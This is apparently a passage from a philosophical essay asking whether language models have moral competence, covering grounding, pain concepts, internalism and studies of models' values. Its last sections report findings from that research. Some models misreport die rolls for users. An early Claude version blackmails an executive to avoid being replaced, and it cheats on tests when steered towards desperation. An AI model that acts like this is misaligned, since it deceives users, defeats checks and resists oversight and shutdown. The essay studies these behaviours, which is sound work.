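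Suppose Ana walks over and finds the man unhurt and napping. "The cyclist is hurt" must now be withdrawn, but it is Ana who discovers this. The proposal therefore gives a decent reason to call the chatbot's sentence meaningful, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is sensitive to the man's condition. If the chatbot changes its advice when Ana tells it what she found, that is some evidence that it is sensitive to descriptions of his condition.

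Leighton also distinguishes norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility. A norm-sensitive system tracks the norms of conversation and adjusts to them. In his example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Louvre. When the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and mentions a replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. A norm-responsible agent also recognises its claims as its own and accepts that they bind it. Leighton thinks that models lack this entirely. After a reset, a model may repeat a mistake it has just corrected. It may also reason its way to opposite verdicts on the same dilemma when someone frames the question differently, without recognising any need to reconcile them. Giving it a memory would let it look up its earlier claims, but wouldn't by itself make it stand by them.

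This shows less than Leighton suggests. A man with severe amnesia who says "That cyclist is hurt" has made a claim, even if he will have forgotten it by tomorrow, and he can defend it or take it back while the conversation lasts. But it would be unwise to rely on his promise of a lift on Friday. Forgetting between conversations is therefore a much better reason to deny that a model can make promises than to deny that it can commit itself to anything. Leighton also says that his analysis concerns current systems, yet that better training won't close the gap because the gap is conceptual. If a future model's earlier statements reliably constrained its later ones, and it explained or withdrew whatever conflicted with them, it would seem to have at least part of what he says is missing.

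### Correction within a conversation

A model that apologises when a user corrects it may be responding only to the user's displeasure. To keep score, it would have to tell which challenges remove an entitlement and which don't. In one of the older experiments that Semler cites, models gave up correct answers after invalid objections, as one would expect from a system that tracks displeasure.

Ana's case suggests some better tests. Suppose the chatbot has said that she should stop because the man is hurt:

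- A user replies, "You're wrong, his jacket is red." The chatbot should stand its ground.
- A user says that the man was only resting. The chatbot should withdraw "he's hurt" and "Ana should stop", keep "Ana promised", and go back to "Ana should drive on".
- A user who described the road as empty later mentions a doctor who was kneeling beside the man all along. The chatbot should point out the conflict, since it has to keep the user's score as well as its own.

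The last two are harder than apologising, because the chatbot has to work out which other claims a change affects. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* proposes a measure of a similar ability, roughly how well a model stands by what its claims commit it to. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies Brandom's standard to a short answer by Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He asks whether a model that explains itself is giving reasons or only producing prose that looks like reasons. That is the right question, but one answer from one model can't show much about models in general.

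If a model reliably passed such tests, Fenoglio's claim that models keep no score would be hard to maintain in any ordinary sense of the phrase. He could say that the model keeps score only as a stadium scoreboard does, by showing what people have decided and entered. But this model would itself infer that a resting cyclist is no reason to stop. It might still lack the authority of an umpire, whose calls count because others have agreed to accept them.

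A good scorekeeper can also work from bad rules. People write things like "He wasn't wearing a helmet, so it's his own fault", and a model could learn to apply that inference consistently. Its training text also includes objections to such remarks, which give it some evidence about which inferences are disputed, but the objectors aren't always right either. A model could learn what people treat as reasons and how they argue over them, and still side with those who blame the cyclist. Inferentialism therefore significantly weakens premise 2 but doesn't quite refute it.

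## Whether moral concepts need experience of harm and welfare

The inferentialist reply works less well for "hurt" than for "promise". This is a serious gap in ethics because many moral reasons depend on whether someone is hurt or better off. A critic can grant that a language model learns from text what promises, excuses and apologies are, and still say that the model has no idea what it is for the cyclist to be in pain.

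### Harnad's dictionary

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, named the general problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). The problem is how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters. A person who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, but someone with no first language would keep looking up characters forever without learning what any of them meant.

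Harnad answered that some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols. A child learns "horse" and "stripes" by seeing examples and learning to tell them from other things. She can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and will recognize one when she sees it. Most words can be learned from descriptions in this way, provided the definitions eventually lead back to words learned from examples, like "horse".

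Critics now bring the same charge against language models. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, a report on four experiments, describes models that also take in images or other kinds of input as a potential solution. This might work for "horse", but it is much less clear that it would work for "pain". A photograph of the cyclist shows blood and a grimace, but the pain isn't visible in the way stripes are.

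### Why ethics may be the harder case

The parrot objection has a basis here that it lacks in arithmetic. Definitions of "wrong" soon lead to "harm", then to "suffering" and "pain", which seem to refer to something that one has to feel. If so, neither text nor a camera can supply that feeling, and a model could follow every link from "wrong" to "pain" without having it. Someone can make this argument and still accept the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Delphi's high scores and everything that inferentialists say about promises.

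According to Semler, the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues that we can use the concept "morally wrong" itself correctly only if we know when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares it to the concept "red", using the example of a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light coming from whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she can't grasp why one colour goes with calm and another with tiredness, because those connections depend on what the colours look like. Likewise, someone without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means, however well she sorted wrong acts from right ones.

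Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, treats the capacity to feel pain as central to moral agency. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity, protect the vulnerable and sometimes betray people, without feeling pain, guilt or sympathy. She argues that they would not be moral agents, and that algorithms are zombies of a limited kind, since they can replace people in some tasks but feel nothing. In one example, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain.

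She thinks that understanding what it means to hurt somebody requires some first-hand knowledge of pain, though not of every kind. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

Parts of Véliz's paper are out of date. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently, but a user can now change a chatbot's advice about Ana by mentioning that the cyclist was only resting. She also expects machines to rely on stand-ins for morality, such as a rule against making people cry, which goes wrong when a child needs a vaccination. Current chatbots have no difficulty with that case. These changes don't affect her claim about pain, because the zombie behaves exactly as a person would, and she doesn't predict that it will hurt people more often.

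### Moral judgement without a rulebook

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). According to John Danaher's summary on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), they argue that no machine can exercise moral judgement, because people would first have to write moral judgement down as a complete list of principles, and they can't.

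The claim that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules has respectable support. John McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that people's moral judgement uses general principles at all. Purves and his co-authors take no position on whether it uses conscious experience, practical wisdom, or an ability to adjust principles and verdicts to each other, but they think a programmed computer can never have any of these.

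Danaher replies that machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from many cases, so nobody has to write them down. This was mostly a hope in 2015, but it now fairly describes how developers build language models. Semler adds that if the problem is the use of rulebooks, it is a problem with one way of programming machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

Danaher also asks what we should do if a machine without moral judgement makes fewer mistakes than a human with it. In his example, a soldier with good moral judgement is slow and misreads the scene, so he picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the machine, a weapon. Purves and his co-authors accept that this objection has force, and rely mainly instead on the principle that combatants must act for the right reasons. That principle concerns motives, so a machine could fail to meet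 it even if it had every moral concept.

Only one part of their first argument remains, the possibility that some moral knowledge can't be put into words at all, either as rules or as descriptions of cases. Felt experience is the obvious candidate, which brings us back to Véliz and Rodogno.

### Semler's third-person concept of pain

Semler replies that there is more than one way to have the concept of pain. The first-person concept comes from feeling pain, but we use a third-person concept when we think about somebody else's pain. A being with only the third-person concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. It would lack part of the concept, but nobody has the whole of any concept, and Semler thinks it would have enough to know what it owes to others.

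By this standard Rodogno's blind woman has the concept of red. Semler compares her with Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about the world but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers have long argued over whether Mary learns anything new when she first sees red. Semler points out that they seem to agree she had the concept of red beforehand. The blind woman could also learn that blue makes people calm, and might work out for herself that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red.

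Semler argues, against Véliz, that our moral understanding depends less on our own experience than we suppose. Mel has been sad now and then, but that doesn't entitle her to say she understands depression, and a depressed friend might reasonably object if she did. We can't imagine what pain is like for an octopus, yet we understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. These examples count against the idea that we understand other people's suffering by recalling our own. They are less effective against Véliz's weaker claim, because everyone in them has felt something. People might never have thought that octopus pain mattered if their own pain had never bothered them.

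### What the missing part would change

Imagine a different Mary, who knows a great deal about pain but has never felt any until she stubs her toe. The experience would hardly teach her why she shouldn't kick people, because she knew that already. But she might well find that pain is much worse than she thought, in which case some of her earlier judgements about how badly off other people were must have been wrong.

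Semler quotes a remark by Lidal Dror, who writes about oppression, that what really matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like. Experience could help most in judging how much someone is hurt. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot to help her choose between two treatments, one of which often causes a constant ringing in the ears and the other a constant itch. A friend who has had neither can start from noises and itches she has known, while the chatbot can use only what people have written. The chatbot may well do better than the friend with these common complaints, since thousands of sufferers have described them. It would be in a worse position if the side effects were so new that patients had barely described them. The friend could at least try to imagine them, although people's guesses about conditions they have never had aren't very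 reliable.

If this is right, a lack of experience should mainly affect judgements of how bad unfamiliar harms are. It should make little difference in the promise case, because the description alone establishes that lying injured on an empty road is worse than missing a flight.

### People who have never seen colours or felt pain

Researchers can study people who lack the relevant experience to see what they know without it. Colour is the better-studied example. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people born with little or no sight understood colour concepts much as sighted people do.

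In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Kim and colleagues asked sighted people and people born blind about the colours of real and made-up objects. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations of why. From language, the blind participants had evidently learned how colour works better than they had learned which things have which colour. This is encouraging for a text-only system, because grasping a moral reason is more like knowing why stop signs match than knowing that they are red.

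The closest human parallel to Véliz's zombie is a person with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition in which someone grows up without ordinary physical pain. *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared about a dozen such people with a comparison group on three tasks. They gave much the same ratings as the comparison group when asked how much situations described in words would hurt, and they did about as well at recognising pain in faces. But when they watched video clips of people getting hurt without any visible or audible reaction, their ratings of the pain were lower and more variable. Among them, those who scored higher on a measure of emotional empathy judged the pain to be greater, a pattern not found in the comparison group.

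So people who had never felt pain could judge it well from a description, which is also what a chatbot is given about the cyclist. They underestimated the pain when they had to infer it from the event alone. This fits the suggestion that experience helps most with judging severity, but the study is too small to establish that.

Brain scans show that when people with this condition watch others in pain, two regions that respond to pain in most people, the insula and the cingulate cortex, still become active. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that other regions at the front of the brain also become active, and suggests that these people may rely more on reasoning about the other person's point of view. *Pain suffering and the self* describes a similar finding in people born without a particular body part. They seem to understand an injury to that part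 in someone else by inference, and seeing it still distresses them.

These people have never felt pain, but they have been frightened, lonely and bored, and they know what it is to want something to stop. That distress is a reason to be cautious about applying any of this to machines. Their case is still good evidence against Véliz's claim that understanding pain requires having felt it. She could make the weaker claim that it requires having felt bad in some way, but no human case could test that, because everyone has felt bad in some way.

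### Comparing models' concepts with people's

Xu and colleagues looked directly at language models for the effects of missing experience. They took about 4,442 English words that thousands of people had rated on 18 scales, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini for the same ratings. Seven of the scales, including valence (how good or bad a thing is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is), weren't about particular senses or movements. Six measured how far people experience the thing through a given sense, such as smell, and five measured how far they experience it through actions of a given body part, such as the hand.

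The researchers used the agreement between one person's ratings and another's as a benchmark. On the seven more general scales, they found no sign that a model's agreement with people fell below this benchmark in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and GPT-4 was the model in all six.

The result on valence probably matters most for ethics. GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, ranked words from bad to good much as people do, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Text evidently contains a lot of information about what people find bad, even if much less about what it is like to smell a flower or use one's arms.

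GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text. They tended to improve most over the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM on scales where people's ratings correlated strongly with their ratings for vision, as one would expect if the images helped. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 26% between PaLM and Gemini. The models' ratings for touch improved too, perhaps because people can often tell how something would feel by looking at it. But the companies had published little about how they trained these models, which may have differed in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to images. Images also can't easily explain the results for interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's own body, which is the nearest scale to pain. GPT-4 almost reached the human benchmark there, while Gemini was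 further from it than GPT-3.5 was.

Newer models have caught up on some of this. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 of them. In one experiment, the models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to 14 named dimensions, including colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. The paper gives two estimates of the highest score one could expect, 0.89 and 0.78, so the remaining gap is either modest or almost nothing. Larger models did much better than small ones on the senses, but nearly all of them were still weak on movement.

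The results were very different when nobody named the dimensions. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that each brought to mind. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. The models mentioned feelings and other inner states much less often than people did, and gave more words that were merely associated with the noun. No model's pattern of answers correlated above 0.37 with the human pattern, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models did no better. A second experiment with different words gave a similar result.

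Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these dimensions when asked about them but don't draw on them as people do when answering freely. They attribute this to training on text. Post-training may also be responsible, since it rewards chatbots for sounding like reference works, which leave out personal experiences such as a favourite concert. This difference could matter in moral cases. A model told that the cyclist is in pain has been given the relevant reason, but one told only that a manager read out an employee's mistakes at a staff party has to infer the humiliation. It would be worth testing whether models overlook such harms more often than people do, because listing a noun's properties is very different from giving advice.

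### Reference through other speakers

Another reply to Harnad is that words don't need grounding in each speaker's own experience. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell the difference. Saul Kripke made a similar point about names in *Naming and Necessity*. Someone gives a person a name, and it passes from speaker to speaker, so a man who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still talk about him. Philosophers call such views externalist because they hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

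Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Bender and Koller treat training text as pure form, but Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people wrote it to talk about actual trees, physicists and injuries. If a man can refer to Feynman because his use of the name descends from other people's uses, perhaps a model can too. Bender and Koller's octopus may likewise have been referring to coconuts, even though it would not have recognised one.

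This is a good answer to the claim that a model's words can't be about the world because it has never encountered the things they stand for, but it doesn't prove that they are about the world. On Kripke's account, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from, and whether models have intentions is in dispute. Putnam himself, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), denied that a computer that can converse but has no senses refers to apples, since it would produce the same sentences about them if apples had ceased to exist. His objection is a little weaker against a model that can search for news or use a camera.

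"Wrong" is also a harder case than "elm". Putnam could rely on botanists to identify elms, but there are no moral experts whom everyone accepts, and communities disagree far more about what is wrong than about which trees are elms. "Pain" is an easier case, because almost everyone who wrote the training text had felt pain.

Even if "pain" in a chatbot's reply does refer to pain, this adds little to the chatbot's moral competence. By the same theory of reference, a man who has only overheard the word "gout" can refer to gout without knowing that it is a disease. He can truly say that Ana's friend has gout, but he would have to learn what gout does to people to see that this is a reason to help the friend with his suitcase.

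A text-only system can learn that the cyclist's injury matters because he is in pain, may die, wants help and can't get it from anyone else. If someone then asks why pain matters, most of us can only say that it hurts, and anyone who has been in pain will accept that answer. A system that has never felt anything has to take the badness of pain on trust from the people who wrote its training text, much as Hills's student takes it on trust that plagiarism is wrong. Unlike the student, it may be able to use what it takes on trust to explain why Ana should stop and to notice when the reason no longer applies. The cyclist's injury could then lead it to tell her to stop, even if it lacks the understanding of why injuries matter that we get from having felt pain.

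## Whether moral judgement requires caring

A system could know that the cyclist is in pain, and that pain is bad, without caring whether anyone helps him. Many philosophers think such a system couldn't judge that Ana should stop, because judging that someone ought to do something partly consists in being motivated towards it. If they are right, a language model that cares about nothing makes no moral judgements, however closely its answers follow the moral reasons. This requirement doesn't apply to arithmetic, where someone can judge that seven is prime without wanting it to be.

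### Internalism and the amoralist

The view behind this argument is motivational internalism. In its simplest form, it holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, at least a little. Other motives can be stronger. Ana might judge that she ought to stop, feel some pull to do so, and drive on because she is afraid of the man. But if she felt no pull, an internalist would say that she had not sincerely judged that she ought to stop. Externalists think the link between judgement and motivation is contingent. Most people want to do what they think is right, but someone could make the judgement and not care.

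The externalist David Brink described an amoralist, who knows what morality requires and sees no reason to do it. He drives past the cyclist thinking "I ought to stop" and isn't tempted to. Brink held that we can make sense of such a person, so internalism is false. Internalists usually reply that the amoralist uses "ought" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call obligatory. This reply works quite well for someone who has never cared about anyone, but badly for a kind woman who is so exhausted one afternoon that she can't bring herself to care about something she still believes is wrong.

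Cases like hers have pushed many internalists towards weaker claims, for example that moral judgements motivate anyone who is rational. Another compromise is to compare moral judgements to hearts. A heart that has stopped pumping is still a heart, because pumping is what hearts are for. Likewise, a judgement that doesn't motivate someone can still be a moral judgement if motivating people is what such judgements are for. On this view there could be a few amoralists, but not a whole town of people who had never been motivated by anything they called wrong.

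What follows for a chatbot that says "Ana should stop for the cyclist" depends on which of these views is true:

- For a strict internalist, a chatbot that nothing moves has made no moral judgement. The inverted-commas reading suits it rather well, since its sentence could amount to "people would say that Ana should stop".
- For an externalist, the chatbot's indifference is no objection to its having made the judgement. It is only a reason to worry about what the chatbot will do.
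- On the compromise view, the question is what the chatbot's verdicts are for. Developers train models partly so that a verdict like "this would hurt someone" will stop them from helping. That looks like a purpose of the right kind, although a designer chose it and nobody chose what hearts are for.

Even a strict internalist must accept that the chatbot may give its answer because of the man's injury. If so, the chatbot would have moral competence in the strict sense without having made a moral judgement. The argument from caring therefore counts against the chatbot's competence only if we add caring to the definition of competence, which would make premise 3 of the parrot objection a much stronger claim.

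### What "should" expresses

Expressivists can explain why internalism might be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, they hold that moral sentences are conventional devices for expressing attitudes for or against things. Cognitivists hold instead that moral sentences state beliefs, which can be true or false. Emotivists, who held an early version of expressivism, thought that calling someone virtuous is like cheering for her, which expresses approval without reporting it. If "Ana should stop" works like a cheer for stopping, a speaker who approves of nothing can't say it sincerely.

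A speaker who lacks the attitude that a moral statement conventionally expresses can still make the statement meaningfully, just as insincere applause is still applause. Expressivism therefore gives a critic grounds for calling a chatbot's moral statements insincere, but not for calling them meaningless.

Whether moral judgement requires caring also depends on which attitude moral sentences express. R. M. Hare thought that they prescribe. On his view, someone who says that Ana should stop prescribes stopping for everyone in a relevantly similar position, including himself. If he is sincere, he will be disposed to stop when he is in that position. Allan Gibbard first proposed that moral sentences express acceptance of norms, and in 2003 proposed instead that they express something close to an intention. Very roughly, to think that Ana should stop is to plan to stop if one is ever in her place.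 Neither Hare's disposition nor Gibbard's plan has to be a feeling, so an expressivist of this sort could credit a model with moral judgements if it had states that worked as plans. Such a model is much easier to imagine than one that feels disapproval. On hybrid theories, "lying is wrong" both ascribes some property to lying and expresses disapproval of that property. A model without attitudes might then be able to ascribe the property but not express the disapproval.

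Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, tested whether ordinary English speakers hear an attitude in moral statements by asking them whether sentences like "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" made sense. Participants accepted these less often than matching sentences about somebody else ("but Ann doesn't disapprove of it"). The difference was bigger for "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong", where the speaker disowns the belief itself. Some of the sentences were about volunteering, eating meat or "what she did", so horror at murder can't explain the pattern. Adding "that's my opinion" after "wrong" made it harder for people to accept that the speaker didn't disapprove.

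People therefore infer disapproval from the word "wrong", though less firmly than they infer belief. The study tested only that word, and its results are evidence about what a moral statement conveys. They don't show that disapproval is part of judging, but they do suggest that someone who reads "That would be wrong" from a chatbot will tend to assume that something disapproves.

### Psychopaths as a human test

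Psychopaths are the closest thing to real amoralists. They show little guilt or empathy, and many can say that an act is wrong and then do it anyway. Externalists accept that they are making moral judgements, while internalists doubt it. If each side decides the question by its own definition of moral judgement, evidence about psychopaths can't settle the dispute.

One way to avoid this problem is to look at how people distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most people, including quite young children, say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair put questions like these to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths treated the two kinds of act much alike. Oddly, they insisted that even the conventional violations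 would be wrong if the rules allowed them, perhaps because they wanted to look reformed. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl later tested 109 inmates with a version that made this kind of exaggeration harder. Overall psychopathy scores no longer predicted performance, though some component traits did.

The philosopher Victor Kumar argued in 2016 that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent. He treats moral judgement as a natural kind, whose nature researchers can discover as chemists discovered that of water. On his account, to judge an act morally wrong is to think of it as seriously wrong, wrong in other places too, and wrong whatever the authorities say. Psychopaths seem to have only part of this concept, so they aren't the clear counterexample to internalism that externalists wanted. Kumar still thinks the evidence counts against internalism, because it can't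 explain why psychopaths have these deficits.

The question of whether moral judgement requires caring assumes that moral judgements are a distinct type, and some philosophers doubt this. Sackris and Larsen, in *Are there “Moral” Judgments?*, argue that every attempt to say what makes them distinct has serious shortcomings. *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality* raises a similar doubt with an example from the classroom. Students read Peter Singer's 1972 argument about what rich people owe to the starving and then fail to act on it, although they act on most of their other moral judgements. The paper argues that neither internalists nor externalists can explain this satisfactorily, and that their debate may be moot if moral decisions aren't a distinct kind of decision. In that case, we would have to ask which of a model's verdicts influence its behaviour, instead of whether moral judgement in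 general requires caring.

The comparison with psychopaths carries over to models only in part. A current chatbot will readily say that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher permits and that talking in class isn't. It does well where Blair's psychopaths did badly, but this proves little, because Kumar regards having moral concepts as necessary for moral judgement, not as sufficient. (The chatbot has probably also read about the test.)

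The psychopath and the language model also acquired their concepts differently. The psychopath plausibly has trouble with moral concepts because other people's distress never bothered him much as a child, so he missed some of the lessons that teach most children what "wrong" means. A model might still learn those lessons from the writing of people who cared. And if moral judgement is a natural kind in people, a model's verdicts might be a different kind that does a similar job. We might still call them moral judgements, just as we call two different minerals jade.

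Psychopaths are also dangerous because they want money, sex and status like anyone else but have less to hold them back. This needn't be true of a model. A model that cared about nothing would have no motive either to help the cyclist or to drive past him. A model that training has made very keen to finish its task is more worrying, because it could have a motive to drive past.

### What would count as being moved

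A critic who says that models aren't moved by their moral verdicts may mean that models feel nothing. That argument depends on whether models are conscious, so better behaviour won't answer it. (Whether one needs felt experience to have the concept of harm is a separate question.) Or the critic may mean that the verdicts have no stable effect on what a model does, which researchers can test.

Suppose a model runs the navigation and messages in Ana's car, and it has concluded that she should stop. If this judgement motivates it, it will call an ambulance and tell her friend that she'll be late, even though nobody has asked it an ethical question and the friend keeps messaging to say hurry up. If the judgement doesn't motivate it, it might answer "Ana should stop" when she asks, but otherwise keep looking for the fastest route to the airport.

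A disposition to act counts as moral motivation only if the moral verdict itself helps produce the action. An automatic brake reliably stops for people in the road, but it makes no judgement. If a model does care, what it cares about may also matter. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about things like the person in the road, and that someone who cared only about doing the right thing, whatever that turned out to be, would have a kind of moral fetish. A model trained only to "act ethically" might be motivated in this indirect way. That would still satisfy the simplest kind of internalism, which requires a motive but not an admirable one.

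### What models say and what they do

Several studies have compared the values that models state with the choices they make. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 Reddit posts describing difficult situations. In one, a parent was upset that an ex-partner was taking their three-year-old to play at a new girlfriend's house without discussing it first. Two language models wrote possible responses to each situation, one for each of ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power. The researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models and 47 Americans answered the questions and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values, though each American answered only a little over a hundred of the questions.

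The values in the questionnaire predicted the choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Huang and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap, but it is weak evidence against the models. People showed nearly the same gap, and nobody concludes that they don't make value judgements. Each correlation also rests on only ten values, and with ten points a correlation usually has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The "action" was a choice among four sentences. Any two models chose in almost exactly the same way, and the average person's pattern matched theirs at 0.99. This suggests that the choices depended more on which options were sensible advice than on individual differences in values.

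In a second experiment, four models had to pick the option that best expressed a given value, and they got 88.7% right on average. They did worse when answering as a person who strongly held that value, by up to 6.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. Huang and colleagues treat this as another case of models knowing what to do but being unwilling to do it. However, someone who cares a lot about achievement doesn't always choose the most ambitious option, so some of the answers marked wrong may have portrayed such a person accurately.

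Other researchers have found similar gaps with other methods. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with their choices among 14,784 actions, and found poor agreement that varied with the value, the culture and the topic. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had models write dialogue for 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue often failed to fit the models' stated values, even when the models reasoned explicitly. Writing dialogue is a more demanding test than multiple choice, but it still tests what a model writes that somebody would say, rather than what the model does.

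*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* comes closer to the internalist's question, because it compares models' verdicts on an act with their willingness to help with it. It uses moral dumbfounding, a method in which people hear about harmless but taboo acts and tend to condemn them but struggle to say why. GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 gave judgements like people's, though slightly more lenient. Their judgements of wrongness depended on how much they reported being bothered by an act, not on how harmful they judged it to be, as people's do. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but frequently helped when the researchers asked for help carrying them out. It always refused in a control case where the user was openly malicious.

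A strict internalist could say that GPT-5's condemnations weren't real judgements, since they didn't motivate it. But many people would call it wrong to eat a dead pet and still tell a determined friend how long to cook it, because they think it's the friend's business. GPT-5 may have been weighing the user's freedom against an offence that hurt nobody, and its refusals in the malicious case suggest that its verdicts about harm do affect what it does. To test whether it was weighing anything, one would have to vary how serious the act was and see whether its help declined gradually.

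The record on dishonesty is worse, at least for older models. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), people instructed a model to report die rolls for them. When the instructions amounted to a request for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98% of the time. Compliance fell when the researchers added messages such as a reminder that inaccurate reporting is dishonest. The models already had the information that lying about a die roll is dishonest, but it didn't affect what they did until somebody mentioned it. This is roughly how one would expect an amoralist to behave who follows moral rules only out of politeness.

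Newer models resist more. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes Philosophy Bench (2026), a set of 100 scenarios. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 went along with only 24% of the requests that would have violated a duty. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three models that scored the answers, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, the contrast with the die rolls suggests that developers can train models to act on their verdicts, and that models differ in how much they do so.

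### Emotion concepts that change what Claude does

Asking models how they feel is not a good way to find out what motivates them, and examining their internal workings is more informative. According to Harvard's Ash Center, *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2026) found that four leading models reported feeling conflicted about hard ethical dilemmas and then made sweeping, decisive choices.

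Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write many short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, without using the emotion's name. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". Activity along these vectors depends on more than emotional vocabulary. In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed this activity.

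The researchers could then steer the model by adding a vector to its activity or subtracting it. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and scored the activities the way chess players are scored. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. So these states affect what the model chooses, as well as describing what it is reading about.

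They also affect whether it behaves well. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him 22% of the time. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks with impossible requirements, the model cheated on the tests about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it, sometimes with no sign of emotion in what it wrote.

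Two of the results bear on caring. When a user asked for ways to get young, lower-income players to spend more on a game of chance, the "angry" vector was active while Claude listed the harms and subsided as Claude refused. We would expect this if something like disapproval were motivating Claude, although this was one conversation, and the activity could have accompanied the refusal without causing it. When the researchers steered *against* nervousness, Claude blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations. This slightly resembles the psychopath's lack of fear, but the comparison calls for caution because, as Stanford's Luo Lab comments, it is debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

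More emotion didn't always improve Claude's conduct. Steering it towards "loving" made it encourage a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. A person who cared about the user would have wanted them to get help, so this kind of warmth is not the same as caring.

Caring also lasts. Someone who is worried about the cyclist stays worried while she reads a cheerful text from her friend. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and they work in the same way for Claude, the user and characters in a story. The model can recover the emotion from earlier text, which may partly substitute for a lasting concern. A more durable difference appeared between the base model and the finished model. Their preferences were similar, except that the finished model had a consistently weaker preference for unsafe and misaligned tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues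 don't claim that Claude feels any of this.

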